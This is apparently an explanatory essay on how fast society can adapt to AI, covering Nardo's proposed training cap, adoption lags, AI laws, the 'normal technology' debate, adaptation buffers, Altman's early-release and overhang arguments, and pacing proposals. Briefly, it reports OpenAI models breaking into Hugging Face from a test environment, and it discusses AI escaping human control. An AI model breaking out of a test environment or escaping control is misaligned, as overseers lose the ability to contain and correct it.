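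## How long does society need to adapt, and is that time shrinking?

Firms, schools and legislatures usually need years to adjust to a major technology, while AI companies now release a new leading model every couple of months. Many institutions can skip most models and adjust to the general direction of change, so they don't necessarily fall further behind with every release. The time to adapt has shrunk most for dangers that don't depend on offices adopting AI, such as AI-assisted hacking, where defenders may have only a few months.

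### The adaptive limit

Three weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, Cleo Nardo (2023), in *Excessive AI growth-rate yields little socio-economic benefit*, argued that the economy has an "adaptive limit". The argument goes:

1. The economy can adapt to new technology only up to some maximum rate.
2. Going faster than this generally brings no social or economic benefit.
3. Going faster also brings serious risks and costs.
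4. AI is already going faster.
5. So people should slow it down.

Nardo explained the limit by imagining that OpenAI had released ChatGPT but not GPT-4. Some workers would get more done in the same hours, and others would do the same work in less time. Firms would sell more, rivals would cut their prices, and some previously unprofitable businesses would become viable. Eventually people would have more money, cheaper goods and more free time. But prices, contracts and investments take time to change, so these benefits would spread through the economy over several years.

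Nardo estimated that society needs 5 to 10 years to adjust to ChatGPT, but called this a rough intuition. Students spend 3 to 6 years at university, employees change jobs every 5 to 10 years, and politicians face re-election on a similar timescale. Companies can survive for 5 to 10 years in an economy that no longer suits them, and big government projects take 2 to 10 years. GPT-4 became publicly available in Bing less than three months after ChatGPT's release. Nardo concluded that society would have gained just as much if OpenAI had released GPT-4 between 2028 and 2033.

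Most of these figures describe how long a whole cycle takes, but adaptation can start well before the cycle ends. If one worker in seven changes jobs each year, about 37% will have moved at least once within three years. Most democracies also hold national elections at least every five years. But new staff often learn the old procedures, so a firm can replace half its clerks without changing how it handles a claim. Five to ten years is only a plausible guess for how long it takes to rebuild a large organisation.

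### A speed limit for training

Nardo proposed limiting growth in the largest training runs to 0.2 orders of magnitude a year. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and 10^0.2 is about 1.58, so training runs could grow by 58% a year and would double every 18 months. Nardo's companion post, *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, starts from 10^24 calculations at the beginning of 2022:

Largest permitted training run = 10^24 × 1.58^(years since the start of 2022)

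| Start of year | Largest permitted run (calculations) |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 × 10^24 |
| 2026 | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| 2029 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 2032 | 1 × 10^26 |

By one estimate, OpenAI used 2.8 × 10^25 calculations to train GPT-4, which the cap would not have allowed until 29 March 2029. The proposal therefore amounted to a six-year ban on anything larger than GPT-4. Nardo fixed the starting point in the past so that nobody could get a looser limit by delaying the negotiations. At the time, the largest training runs were growing about 3.2-fold a year (0.5 orders of magnitude). Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* later estimated the growth at about fourfold a year.

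The cap is only loosely connected to the five to ten years. Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, suggested the 0.2 figure, which matches how fast training runs grew before the deep-learning boom of the 2010s. Under the cap, they would grow tenfold in five years and a hundredfold in ten. That pace would suit an economy that needs five to ten years to absorb such an increase, but Nardo gave no evidence that ours does.

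Counting calculations also misses better algorithms, which Kaplan credits with most of the recent growth in Claude's capabilities. Nardo dealt with this by counting an algorithmic improvement as extra computing power. If a new method halves the calculations needed to reach a given test score, a training run that uses it counts double. This makes the cap much stricter. If software became 2.5 times as efficient every year, developers would have to cut the computing power in their largest runs by about 37% a year to stay within 58% growth. Regulators would also have to agree on how much algorithms had improved, even though companies keep many of their methods secret.

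One commenter worried that a cap growing no faster than computer hardware would leave a permanent compute overhang, so that anyone who broke the rules could quickly get far ahead. The cap doubles every 18 months, while Moore's law has chips doubling in complexity every two years, so the cap grows faster by only about 12% a year. If unused computing power would allow a training run 100 times as large as the limit, the gap would take about 40 years to close.

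### Different limits for different institutions

Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) uses Michael Kremer's O-ring theory to explain one reason adaptation takes time. The theory, named after the brittle seals that caused the Challenger disaster, holds that the most fragile or hardest-to-replace part of a process limits the speed of the whole.

For example, suppose AI can do 40% of the work of approving a mortgage, and people have to do the rest. The gain in speed is

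Speed-up = 1 ÷ (share left to people + share done by AI ÷ how much faster AI does it)

| Share done by AI | How much faster AI does it | Speed-up of the whole process |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10 times | 1.56 times |
| 40% | Instantly | 1.67 times |
| 60% | 10 times | 2.17 times |

Once a model does its 40% of the work ten times as fast, doing it instantly would hardly help the bank, but taking over another 20% would help much more. So a faster succession of models may bring very little benefit unless the new models remove some of the bottlenecks, in which case it can bring a lot.

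Nardo's claim that going too fast brings no benefit is too strong. Nardo defended it by pointing out that standard economic theory doesn't predict what happens when an economy is far from equilibrium, but the lack of a prediction doesn't show that the benefit is zero. People can also gain from a better tool before their employer reorganises anything, as British civil servants did when they used Copilot to summarise reports.

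The harms Nardo listed, which include unemployment, fraud and human extinction, would happen on very different schedules. Employers have to adopt AI before they can replace anyone with it, while a fraudster only has to open an account. A system capable of causing extinction might do so from inside the company that built it, before any customer had used it. Slower office adoption would therefore help a great deal with unemployment but perhaps not at all with fraud or extinction.

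Nardo cited the short gap between two releases as evidence that AI had already passed the limit. That gap shows that developers change models faster than firms change procedures, but not that firms face more change than they can handle. Most American firms weren't using AI around the start of 2026, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 57% of the adopters used it in three functions or fewer.

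### Skipping a generation

The strongest objection to the adaptive limit, raised by a commenter, is that society doesn't have to adjust to each model in turn. The effects of GPT-4 would unfold over the same years as those of ChatGPT, and firms that started late would never spend money building procedures around the weaker tool. Another commenter compared this to developing countries that adopted mobile phones without first laying landlines.

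Nardo replied that the total amount of change still matters. ChatGPT might force about 10% of labour to move to different work, and GPT-4 perhaps another 4%. Spreading those moves over 5 to 10 years would be better than cramming them into three months, because sudden mass unemployment does lasting damage.

Both points can be partly right. Suppose each adjustment takes eight years. If the economy adapts to ChatGPT first and then to GPT-4, 1.25% of labour moves each year for eight years, followed by 0.5% a year for another eight. If it skips straight to GPT-4, 1.75% moves each year for eight years. Skipping halves the total time but makes each of the first eight years 40% more disruptive. Even 1.75% is small compared with the 10 to 20% of workers who change jobs every year by Nardo's own estimate, although finding a new occupation is much harder than finding a new employer.

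However, Nardo's reply conflicts with the rest of the argument. Nardo thought GPT-4 could wait because employers take years to lay people off. If that is true, employers will spread out the job losses however quickly OpenAI releases its models. The losses would come close together only if employers moved much faster, for example because an AI could replace a remote worker without any reorganisation.

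### How long electrification took

In 1990, the economist Paul David made the best-known comparison between computers and an earlier technology, electric power. *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023) recounts that electric motors drove less than 5% of factory machinery in 1900, about two decades after Edison's first power stations. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) puts electricity's share of the power used in American manufacturing at just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929.

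Factory owners had good reasons to wait before switching to electric power. Their buildings and machines still worked, and were designed around a central steam engine or water wheel that turned long overhead shafts. Many owners at first used electric motors to turn sections of the old shafting, which left the factory much as it was. The large gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then put up lighter, single-storey buildings, arrange the machines in the order the work required, and repair one department without stopping the others. Before such factories could become common, architects and engineers had to learn how to design them, and manufacturers needed cheap electricity, which most didn't have until after about 1914.

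Productivity growth in American manufacturing rose quickly in the 1920s. Counting both labour and capital, productivity had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, but it grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries. Electricity was only one cause. Mass immigration from Europe had ended and industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher relative to other prices than a decade earlier, so employers had a strong reason to use workers more efficiently.

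AI should spread faster than electric motors did, because an office can start using a new model without waiting for its building to wear out. Redesigning the work, and finding people who know how to do that, could still take years. Averages can also be misleading. Manufacturers had about 40 years to adapt to the electric motor, but their workers and managers went through much of the disruption in ten years.

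### Adoption lags across countries

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and finds that, on average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The 2008 working version gave an average of 47 years with a standard deviation of 39, so the average is a poor predictor for any particular technology. Newer technologies spread faster than older ones, and this trend began long before digital technology.

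*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extended this work to 31 technologies, including recent digital ones. The average lag was 41 years, but it fell from 50 years for pre-1950 technologies to 15 years for post-2000 ones.

Part of that fall may appear only because recent technologies have had less time to spread. A technology invented in 2005 can't yet have taken 40 years to reach any country, and countries that haven't adopted it may not appear in the data, so the slowest adoptions of recent technologies are likely to be missing.

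These lags also measure how long a technology takes to reach a country, not how long people need once it is there, and most of the countries in the data are not rich. ChatGPT opened to users in most countries at once, so for AI the delay in reaching a country has almost disappeared. Countries can still differ in how intensively they use a technology. Fink and colleagues found that developing economies use the technologies they adopt only about half as intensively as advanced economies do.

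### How long AI laws take

Recent AI laws have taken between one and five years to get from proposal to use.

| Law | Proposed | Final approval | Takes effect | Time from proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | May 2024 | August 2024, in stages | 3 years 3 months |
| EU AI Act, powers over providers of general-purpose models | | | August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | About 1 year |
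| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 1 year 10 months |

The European Commission proposed its AI law 19 months before ChatGPT came out, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models while negotiating it. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026), the Commission gained the power to evaluate these models and fine their suppliers on 2 August 2026, almost four years after ChatGPT's release.

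The American state laws look much faster, partly because they are narrower. California also had a head start, because its legislature had already passed a bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. Counting from that bill's introduction in February 2024, California took almost two years.

Legislatures can also write laws that don't need updating for each new generation of models. New York's RAISE Act covers large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). They must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Because the law applies to developers rather than to a particular model, it will cover systems built after legislators wrote it. OpenAI released GPT-5, GPT-6 Astra and several other models between the bill's introduction and November 2026, and none of them made the bill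 obsolete.

But these rules mostly cover what AI companies must disclose. Courts still have to decide for themselves how to treat evidence that AI may have fabricated, and schools have to decide how to mark coursework. Both may not start until they face the problem.

### Signs of strain in 2026

Students seem to have reacted fairly quickly. Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026) reported that undergraduate enrolment in American computer and information science programmes fell more than 12% that autumn, while total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly. Over two years, these programmes lost 18% of their undergraduates and 27% of their graduate students.

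Press coverage has linked the fall in computer science enrolment to AI and the loss of entry-level coding jobs, but enrolment counts don't show why students chose something else. Fewer foreign students, or weak hiring unrelated to AI, could explain part of the fall. If AI is the main cause, students responded in less time than it takes to complete a degree. That response wasn't necessarily a good one, because someone who avoided computer science in 2026 due to that year's job market would otherwise have graduated into the job market of about 2030.

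Computer security shows how adapting in a hurry can cause new problems. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency within a week. The Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) reported that the government and the companies had no evidence that the outages were connected or caused by a cyberattack. However, organisations were racing to patch flaws that AI had found, and hurried patches can cause faults. The US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to this kind of patching.

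An organisation that installs a security patch within a day closes the hole before most attackers can use it, but has little time to check whether the patch breaks anything. Waiting a month allows time for testing but gives attackers longer to use the hole. If AI finds flaws faster than organisations can test the patches, organisations have to accept a higher risk of either attacks or faulty patches.

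### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are the best-known defenders of the view that society has time to adapt. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they predicted that AI would transform the economy over decades. They call AI "normal" in the sense that people can treat it as a powerful tool and stay in control of it, as they have with other technologies. They don't mean that it will be unimportant, since they also call electricity and the internet normal.

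They separate several stages that people often treat as one. Researchers improve a model, and companies turn it into products. Users then have to learn what the products are good for, and organisations have to change their procedures, contracts and sometimes the law. Each stage has its own speed limit, and better models don't remove the limits on the later ones. Air traffic control still depends on mid-20th-century technology, even though the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

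*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, September 2025) argues that "deployment is not diffusion", meaning that people can have access to a new ability without using it. Almost a year after OpenAI introduced reasoning models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day.

The guide also conceded that people have less time to adapt to AI than they had with the internet. A family that heard about the internet in the early 1990s could put off deciding about it because computers were expensive. They might try it at work or at a friend's house first, and by the time they bought a computer they had some idea of how to use it. With AI, people can try a new use as soon as they hear about it, so not using it becomes an active choice.

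The time available to make decisions can shrink even if use grows slowly. A hospital that lets its doctors use AI only for dictation still has to decide, within weeks of a new model's release, whether they may ask the new model about diagnoses. It may have to decide again two months later. These decisions take up managers' time even when the answer is no, and adoption figures don't measure that time.

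The evidence so far favours Narayanan and Kapoor on the economy. Paid use of office AI is still limited, and nobody can yet see a large effect on national productivity. But change that starts slowly can speed up later, as factory electrification did. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, accepted that AI's effects might arrive gradually at first but denied that this made AI continuous with past technologies.

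Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged in the guide that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. They still expected outside obstacles to remain, since an AI can't get a medical device approved by redesigning its own software. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 talk to a conference of AI researchers, Narayanan said that the framework holds "unless and until" something like self-improvement breaks the pattern. He also observed that programmers and AI researchers had faced the question of how to adapt before the lawyers and journalists he had been writing about.

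### Dangers that don't wait for offices

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI was affecting jobs slowly, but was much more worried about hacking and biological weapons. He argued that AI is unusual because even its developers don't know what abilities a new model will have, and that this could justify governments keeping dangerous products off the market.

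In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan accepted an important part of the objection, that attackers don't have to go through the slow process of organisational adoption. A hospital may need budget approval, staff training and legal advice before it can improve its defences, while a criminal trying to break into its computers needs none of these. Slow diffusion therefore gives society more time to deal with job losses but less protection against attack, because the defenders are among the organisations that adopt slowly.

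Kapoor and Narayanan still opposed strict limits on who can use advanced models. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is very hard to get, but AI has no equivalent bottleneck. They estimated that the best publicly available models are at most a few months behind the leading ones. If restrictions can delay access by only a few months, they argued, governments should use that time to build *resilience*, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

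Kapoor and Narayanan used security tools as a precedent. Fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks, have long found flaws on a scale that people can't match. Anyone could download them, yet they helped defenders more than attackers, because defenders know their own systems better and can repair what they find. Kapoor and Narayanan admitted that earlier transitions were painful. In the early years of the internet, for example, a 15-year-old could take major websites offline. The precedent is also more reassuring for Google than for a rural hospital that has nobody to run the tools or install the repairs.

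Use inside AI companies doesn't depend on office adoption either. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face from a test environment rather than a customer's computer, and AI companies can automate their own research without selling anything. Narayanan and Kapoor's framework depends on people having many chances to intervene between the development of an ability and its effects. There are far fewer chances inside an AI company, because the company is both developer and user, and outsiders may not know that the ability exists.

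### Using the time before a capability spreads

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi, Greaves and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm from a given AI ability once it has spread to a given extent, as opposed to trying to stop the spread. It groups the ways to adapt into avoiding a harmful use, defending against it and remedying the damage afterwards.

The police can deter voice-cloning fraud, for example, by prosecuting criminals. A bank can ring customers back on a known number before making a large transfer, and it can refund victims. It needs no access to the cloning software to do either, and it can prepare before the first fraud if it knows that convincing clones are possible.

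In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, used the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a leading company first developing a dangerous AI ability and that ability becoming widely available. At first only a few organisations can afford to reproduce it, but the cost falls until almost anyone can. Toner argued that governments can't prevent this spread for long, so they should use the buffer to prepare.

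A rough estimate of the buffer's length is

Buffer in years = log(first cost ÷ cost an attacker can afford) ÷ log(yearly fall in cost)

Suppose the first model with a particular ability costs $100 million to train, and a criminal group can spend $1 million. If the cost falls fivefold a year, the group has to wait about 2.9 years before it can train its own, and if it falls tenfold, two years. Algorithmic progress shortens the time society has to adapt because it makes existing abilities cheaper to copy. A company can also end the wait immediately by publishing the model, selling access to it without good safeguards or letting someone steal it.

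Actual buffers in 2026 were probably much shorter than two years. Anthropic followed its restricted Mythos model with a safeguarded public model of the same class in less than three months. That is enough time for a software company to repair its most serious flaws, but not for a legislature to pass any of the laws in the table or for most hospitals to replace an old computer system.

Slower measures therefore have to begin before anyone demonstrates the ability. Kapoor and Narayanan recommended screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials and helping schools, hospitals and power companies test their defences. These steps would be worthwhile even if no attacker ever used AI, so governments don't need an accurate forecast to justify them. But they need legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, which Kapoor and Narayanan consider the US government particularly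 bad at.

Outsiders can use a buffer only once they know it has started. OpenAI's August warning about Astra gave defenders 27 days to prepare before the release, and somewhat longer in practice because ordinary customers didn't get the most advanced hacking skills. Without the warning, most defenders would have started preparing on release day.

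## Does releasing models early give society more time or less?

Early release usually gives people more time to get used to each new AI ability, but it may also make the most powerful systems arrive sooner. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much time is lost now, how much is gained later, and how much more useful the later time would be. Sam Altman has made the best-known argument for accepting it. Part of his argument concerns spare computing power, which releasing products does little to reduce.

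### Altman's case for moving early

In February 2023, about three months after launching ChatGPT, OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman's account of its strategy. He defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. He made two arguments that are easy to confuse.

Altman wanted OpenAI to release gradually stronger models and learn from the results. People could then try the technology, businesses could adapt and governments could write rules while the stakes were still fairly low. He hoped developers would then face fewer situations where they had only "one shot to get it right".

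The other was about when to build AGI. Altman sorted the possibilities by whether AGI comes soon or late, and by whether takeoff is slow or fast. By takeoff he meant the period from the first AGI to much more powerful successors. He wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was AGI soon with a slow takeoff. With invented dates, the four combinations might look like this:

| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
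|---|---|---|
| AGI soon | 2030 to 2036 | 2030 to 2031 |
| AGI late | 2045 to 2051 | 2045 to 2046 |

Late AGI with a slow takeoff looks better than Altman's choice of early AGI with a slow takeoff, because takeoff lasts the same six years and people get 15 more years to prepare. Wanting AGI soon makes sense only if waiting makes a slow takeoff less likely. Altman gave two reasons to think it does. AI companies would find it easier to coordinate if AGI came soon, and there would be less of a compute overhang (spare computing power that could quickly go into stronger AI).

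Some outsiders who didn't fully accept the argument tried to state it as strongly as they could. In their version it has four premises:

1. A slow, continuous takeoff is safer than a sudden one.
2. It is more likely if AGI comes soon.
3. Time during takeoff is worth more than time before it.
4. People can get through a slow takeoff safely even if it starts soon.

They admitted that they understood the fourth premise least, because it depends mostly on how hard it is to make AI do what people intend.

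### Is a gradual takeoff safer?

Gradual progress in AI is probably safer than a sudden jump. Regulators mostly respond to problems they have seen, and safety researchers learn more from existing systems than from hypothetical ones. Developers also hope to use each generation of AI to help check the next, which should work better when the next one is only slightly more capable.

Altman showed a draft of his post to an AI safety researcher who doubted that releasing weak systems would help with the most dangerous moment. The researcher expected AI to change sharply at some point, even if companies had released products steadily until then. Safeguards that work on an AI too weak to escape human control might fail on the first one strong enough to escape, and developers would still have only one chance to get that right. The researcher also suspected that "keep releasing" was partly an excuse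 to continue the enjoyable work of making AI more capable. Altman published the sentence about a gradual transition unchanged.

Small steps can also add up to a large risk. If a company makes ten upgrades and each has a 2% chance of causing a disaster, the total chance is about 18%, which is higher than that of a single jump with a 15% chance. But if people learn enough from each upgrade to halve the risk of the next, the total falls to about 4%. The safety of gradual progress therefore depends heavily on whether people learn from it. They may learn the wrong lesson, because every harmless release makes the people who warned about it look alarmist.

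### Is a slow takeoff more likely if AGI comes soon?

The argument about coordination was reasonable in 2023. A few Western companies led the field, most of them acknowledged the risks, and they needed so many chips that it was easy to see who was building what. Over time, more companies might catch up, including Chinese ones, and there would be more money at stake.

However, a successful product attracts rivals. Google hurried to respond to ChatGPT, and Meta later spent heavily to catch up. Altman anticipated something like this and promised that OpenAI would significantly change its release plans if they were accelerating an unsafe race. Defenders of early release reply that rivals would have come anyway, so holding a model back only delays the public's first look at that level of ability until someone else releases something similar. If they are right, releases probably make little difference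 to competition, but that doesn't mean they make coordination easier.

The argument about chips depends on what is limiting AI progress. Suppose the price of computing power halves every two and a half years while AI research stops for 20 years. Computing power that cost $7 trillion at the start would cost about $27 billion at the end, and whoever restarted the research could make an enormous jump. Suppose instead that everyone on Earth, including the people who make chips, sleeps for those 20 years. AGI would arrive 20 years later, but takeoff would be exactly as fast as it would have been without the delay.

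Delay makes takeoff faster only if chips keep improving while something else, such as a missing idea or a ban on training, holds up AI. If developers keep using new chips as soon as they can get them, a later AGI won't necessarily have more spare chips available than an earlier one. An AGI built soon after 2023 could have had plenty, since companies still had a lot of room to increase their largest training runs.

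### Altman's plan for more chips

A year after the post, the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was talking to the United Arab Emirates and other investors about raising up to $7 trillion to make AI chips. In *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely predicted that Altman wouldn't raise that much, but calculated that even 1% of it would nearly double the previous year's global spending on chipmaking equipment. If the supply of chips limits how quickly an AGI can improve, making far more of them brings AGI closer and also speeds up takeoff, which is the opposite of what Altman had said he wanted.

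Some people defended the plan by arguing that developers would use each batch of new chips immediately and find faults as their systems grew, so AI would improve quickly but without a sudden jump. In their view, the danger is that someone discovers how to build AGI when the world is already full of powerful chips being used for other things.

This distinction is fair, but companies can quickly switch chips from serving customers to running a new model. One defender also conceded that Altman's plan would make takeoff somewhat faster, but denied that takeoff would happen overnight. Lovely's criticism therefore seems right. It suggests that the argument about compute overhang had little influence on what Altman did, though it doesn't refute the argument itself.

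### Six months now for three months later

The third premise, that time during takeoff is worth more than time before it, is the most plausible of the four. During takeoff, researchers can study real systems, legislators can see what they are regulating, and people can learn to defend themselves against actual misuse. Paul Christiano guessed that most safety work done long before the danger is less than a tenth as valuable as work done close to it.

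A commenter on the four-premise version roughly estimated the effect of a pause. If better chips and better algorithms each account for half of AI progress, and developers stop work for six months while chipmakers carry on, the chipmakers still produce three months' worth of progress. Developers can use that progress almost as soon as they start again. The pause therefore adds six months at today's level of AI but takes three months off the time needed to get from there to any later level, which arrives three months later than it otherwise would have.

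A company that refuses to pause makes the opposite exchange, losing six months now and gaining three later. It is a good exchange if

Value of a later month ÷ value of a month now > months lost now ÷ months gained later

If early release loses six months now and gains three later, it is a net benefit only if a later month is worth more than twice as much as a month now. Christiano used the same ratio, writing that losing a year now and regaining half a year later is an equal trade if later years are twice as good.

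The exchange rate changes a lot with the cause of progress and with what the pause covers:

| What drives progress during a six-month pause | Months gained later by not pausing | How much more a later month must be worth |
|---|---|---|
| Chips give half of progress; work on algorithms stops | 3 | 2 times |
| Chips give a fifth of progress; work on algorithms stops | 1.2 | 5 times |
| Chips and algorithms both keep improving; only large training runs stop | Nearly 6 | Just over 1 time |

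If algorithms have driven most of the recent progress, as Jared Kaplan of Anthropic says, society would later lose little of the time it gained from a pause on all development. But it could lose nearly all the time it gained from a pause on only large training runs, because researchers would keep finding better algorithms in small experiments and apply them all at once when the pause ended.

The value of a later month also differs between institutions. By Christiano's tenfold estimate, safety researchers should accept all three exchanges. A hospital that needs two years to replace its computer system can use a month equally well at any time, so losing six months and gaining three leaves it three months worse off. A legislature that won't act until it sees harm would not have used the six months, so it comes out ahead, but three months is far less than even the quicker American states have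 needed to pass an AI law.

The later gain is also much less certain than the present loss. Companies can bring AGI closer by working faster, but they can't simply choose a slow takeoff, since its speed may depend mostly on the technology. If working faster has only a one-in-three chance of producing the three extra months, the expected gain is one month, and later time has to be worth six times as much as time now to make up for the loss.

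Another commenter defended haste as a gamble between two equally likely worlds. If takeoff will be fast whatever companies do, hurrying lowers humanity's chance of survival from 1% to 0%. If overhangs matter a lot, hurrying raises it from 5% to 50%. The average is then 25% with haste and 3% without. However, the result depends on these estimates. If hurrying lowers the chance from 10% to 0% in the first world and raises it from 40% to 45% in the second, the average is 22.5% with haste and 25% without.

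Christiano accepts this trade-off in principle but thinks it has become less favorable. He would have liked someone to build GPT-3 in 2010, because developers would then have made the easy improvements earlier, progress would have been slower by the time AI became dangerous, and people would have had longer to respond. He thought faster progress had probably changed from helpful to harmful around the time GPT-3 came out in 2020.

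Releasing a finished model early is often a better trade than building one sooner, since release reduces the time society has only through its effects on money, rivals and research. In the earlier illustrative estimate, all the revenue from office software over about three years brought a goal roughly three weeks closer. If early release lets people see each model six months sooner, most institutions should gladly accept losing three weeks in return. A launch that frightens rivals into spending far more could take away much more time, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

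### Have other technologies had an overhang?

Many people oppose a pause in AI training because they expect AI to leap forward when the pause ends. In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (AI Impacts, December 2023), Jeffrey Heninger looked for a precedent: a technology that had been improving steadily until something outside it, such as a war or a law, stopped its progress. Its main input had to keep improving in the meantime, and the technology had to catch up quickly afterwards. He went through several hundred graphs, from a database of 135 technologies and 21 more detailed case studies, and found no good example.

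The land speed record came closest to catching up after a pause. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War turned industry to other uses, and didn't properly resume until 1963. In the meantime, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft. When someone put one in a car, the record rose very quickly for two years, but it didn't quite return to the old trend, and progress soon stopped again. Few people had put much money into the record, so a more important technology might have made a comparable advance sooner.

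Progress in optical cables stalled and then caught up because engineers needed three separate improvements to work together before they could move to the next generation, not because a law or war had held it back. A law did hold back alcohol, which the United States banned from 1920 to 1933 while industrial methods improved. Heninger couldn't find comparable prices from before and after the ban, but Americans drank less after it than before, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

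He offered some tentative explanations for finding so little:

- Temporary bans tend to last, or to leave stricter rules behind. Biologists halted experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and replaced the halt with strict guidelines a year later. The rules have since loosened but are still tighter than before the halt.
- Investors lose interest in a technology that governments might ban again, and skilled people move to other fields.
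- Makers of the main input lose customers. AI companies buy a large share of advanced chips, so chips would probably improve more slowly during a pause in AI.

Heninger still considered an overhang "bad and plausible" for AI, but thought progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate after a pause, if governments ended the pause at all.

Readers proposed a counterexample in the LessWrong discussion of *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies*. Treaties between the world wars limited battleship construction, while engineers kept improving aircraft. After the treaties lapsed and war came, the United States built 141 aircraft carriers. One reader counted each small escort carrier as 30% of a full-sized one and calculated that the American carrier fleet grew more than eightfold.

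Heninger looked into this with the help of a naval blogger. The available figures for total tonnage showed a possible overhang for the American and perhaps the Italian navy, but for none of the other great powers. Some of the figures were wrong by a factor of about ten. The blogger argued that the United States built so many carriers because it was at war, and would have built a lot of ships in any war with Japan. War seems to explain the number of ships better than an overhang does, although the aircraft on them had improved while shipbuilding was slow.

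AI may be too unusual for these precedents to apply. A better AI might design its successor, which a faster plane can't do, so a small catch-up after a pause could lead to a much larger jump. Researchers have also set many AI records soon after getting better chips. Nuclear power suggests a different pattern. Engineers have designed several generations of better reactors that hardly anyone has built. One reader expected that if governments relaxed the rules, the industry would grow slowly while it trained workers and rebuilt factories, and then grow faster.

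Heninger's study is decent evidence that pauses don't normally end in a sudden catch-up. It is weaker evidence about AI, because he didn't say how many of the technologies had stopped for outside reasons. If only a few had, finding only one partial overhang among them wouldn't be very reassuring.

### More use doesn't mean fewer spare chips

Releasing products can close a *capability* overhang, the gap between what AI can do and what people use it for. It doesn't obviously reduce a *compute* overhang, though Altman's case for developing AGI soon depends on it doing so.

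Suppose a company has a million chips and uses 600,000 of them to run models for office workers. If it then trains an AI that can do research, it could switch those 600,000 chips to running copies of the new AI. It would lose revenue and break some contracts, but it might think the research was worth more. If office sales had paid for another million chips, the company could run even more copies.

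The investment that early products attract limits a later surge only while chip production can't keep up with spending. If those investors also pay for new chip factories, a larger surge becomes possible again.

The two overhangs can even move in opposite directions. In the earlier invented example, the slow offices used AI for 11.2% of tasks in year 3, when it could do 60%. Two years later, the gap between ability and use would be:

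| Share of the gap that offices close each year | Training continues, and AI can do 100% | Training pauses, and AI can still do 60% |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 74 points | 40 points |
| Half | 27 points | 12 points |

A two-year pause would shrink the capability overhang, most of all if offices adopted language models quickly. But the compute overhang would grow during the pause if factories kept making chips.

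People can therefore support quick adoption without supporting quick development. Narayanan came close to this position in slides for a World Bank conference, where he recommended that governments promote diffusion rather than innovation and spend money on things that become more valuable as AI spreads, such as training for workers. He also argued that trying to keep AI in a few hands makes any eventual shock "much more sudden". This argument for smoothing the change doesn't depend on AGI coming soon.

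OpenAI has instead combined more use with more computing power. It began 2026 with its campaign to end the capability overhang. Later, *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, by its finance chief, Sarah Friar, described how better models lead to better products, which bring in more demand and learning, which help OpenAI improve the whole system again. She wrote this on the day OpenAI published the first performance results for Jalapeño, its own chip for running models. If the strategy works, people will use more of what AI can already do, but OpenAI will also have more computing power for its next system.

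### Proposals to control the pace

By 2026 much of the debate had moved from whether to pause AI development to how to pace it. In July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed the same letter as Jan Leike, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) defined pacing as moderating when AI above a given level of ability is built in a particular country or worldwide. They argued that the United States could usefully start alone, because American limits would also slow China, whose companies would have less capable American models to learn from and weaker algorithms to steal.

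The heads of the two leading companies have accepted some version of this. Dario Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the odds of disaster depend on how people build AI, including whether developers are willing, or legally required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong. Tasneem Kanchwala reported in September, in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, that Sam Altman supported safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, but said that pacing didn't mean stopping innovation.

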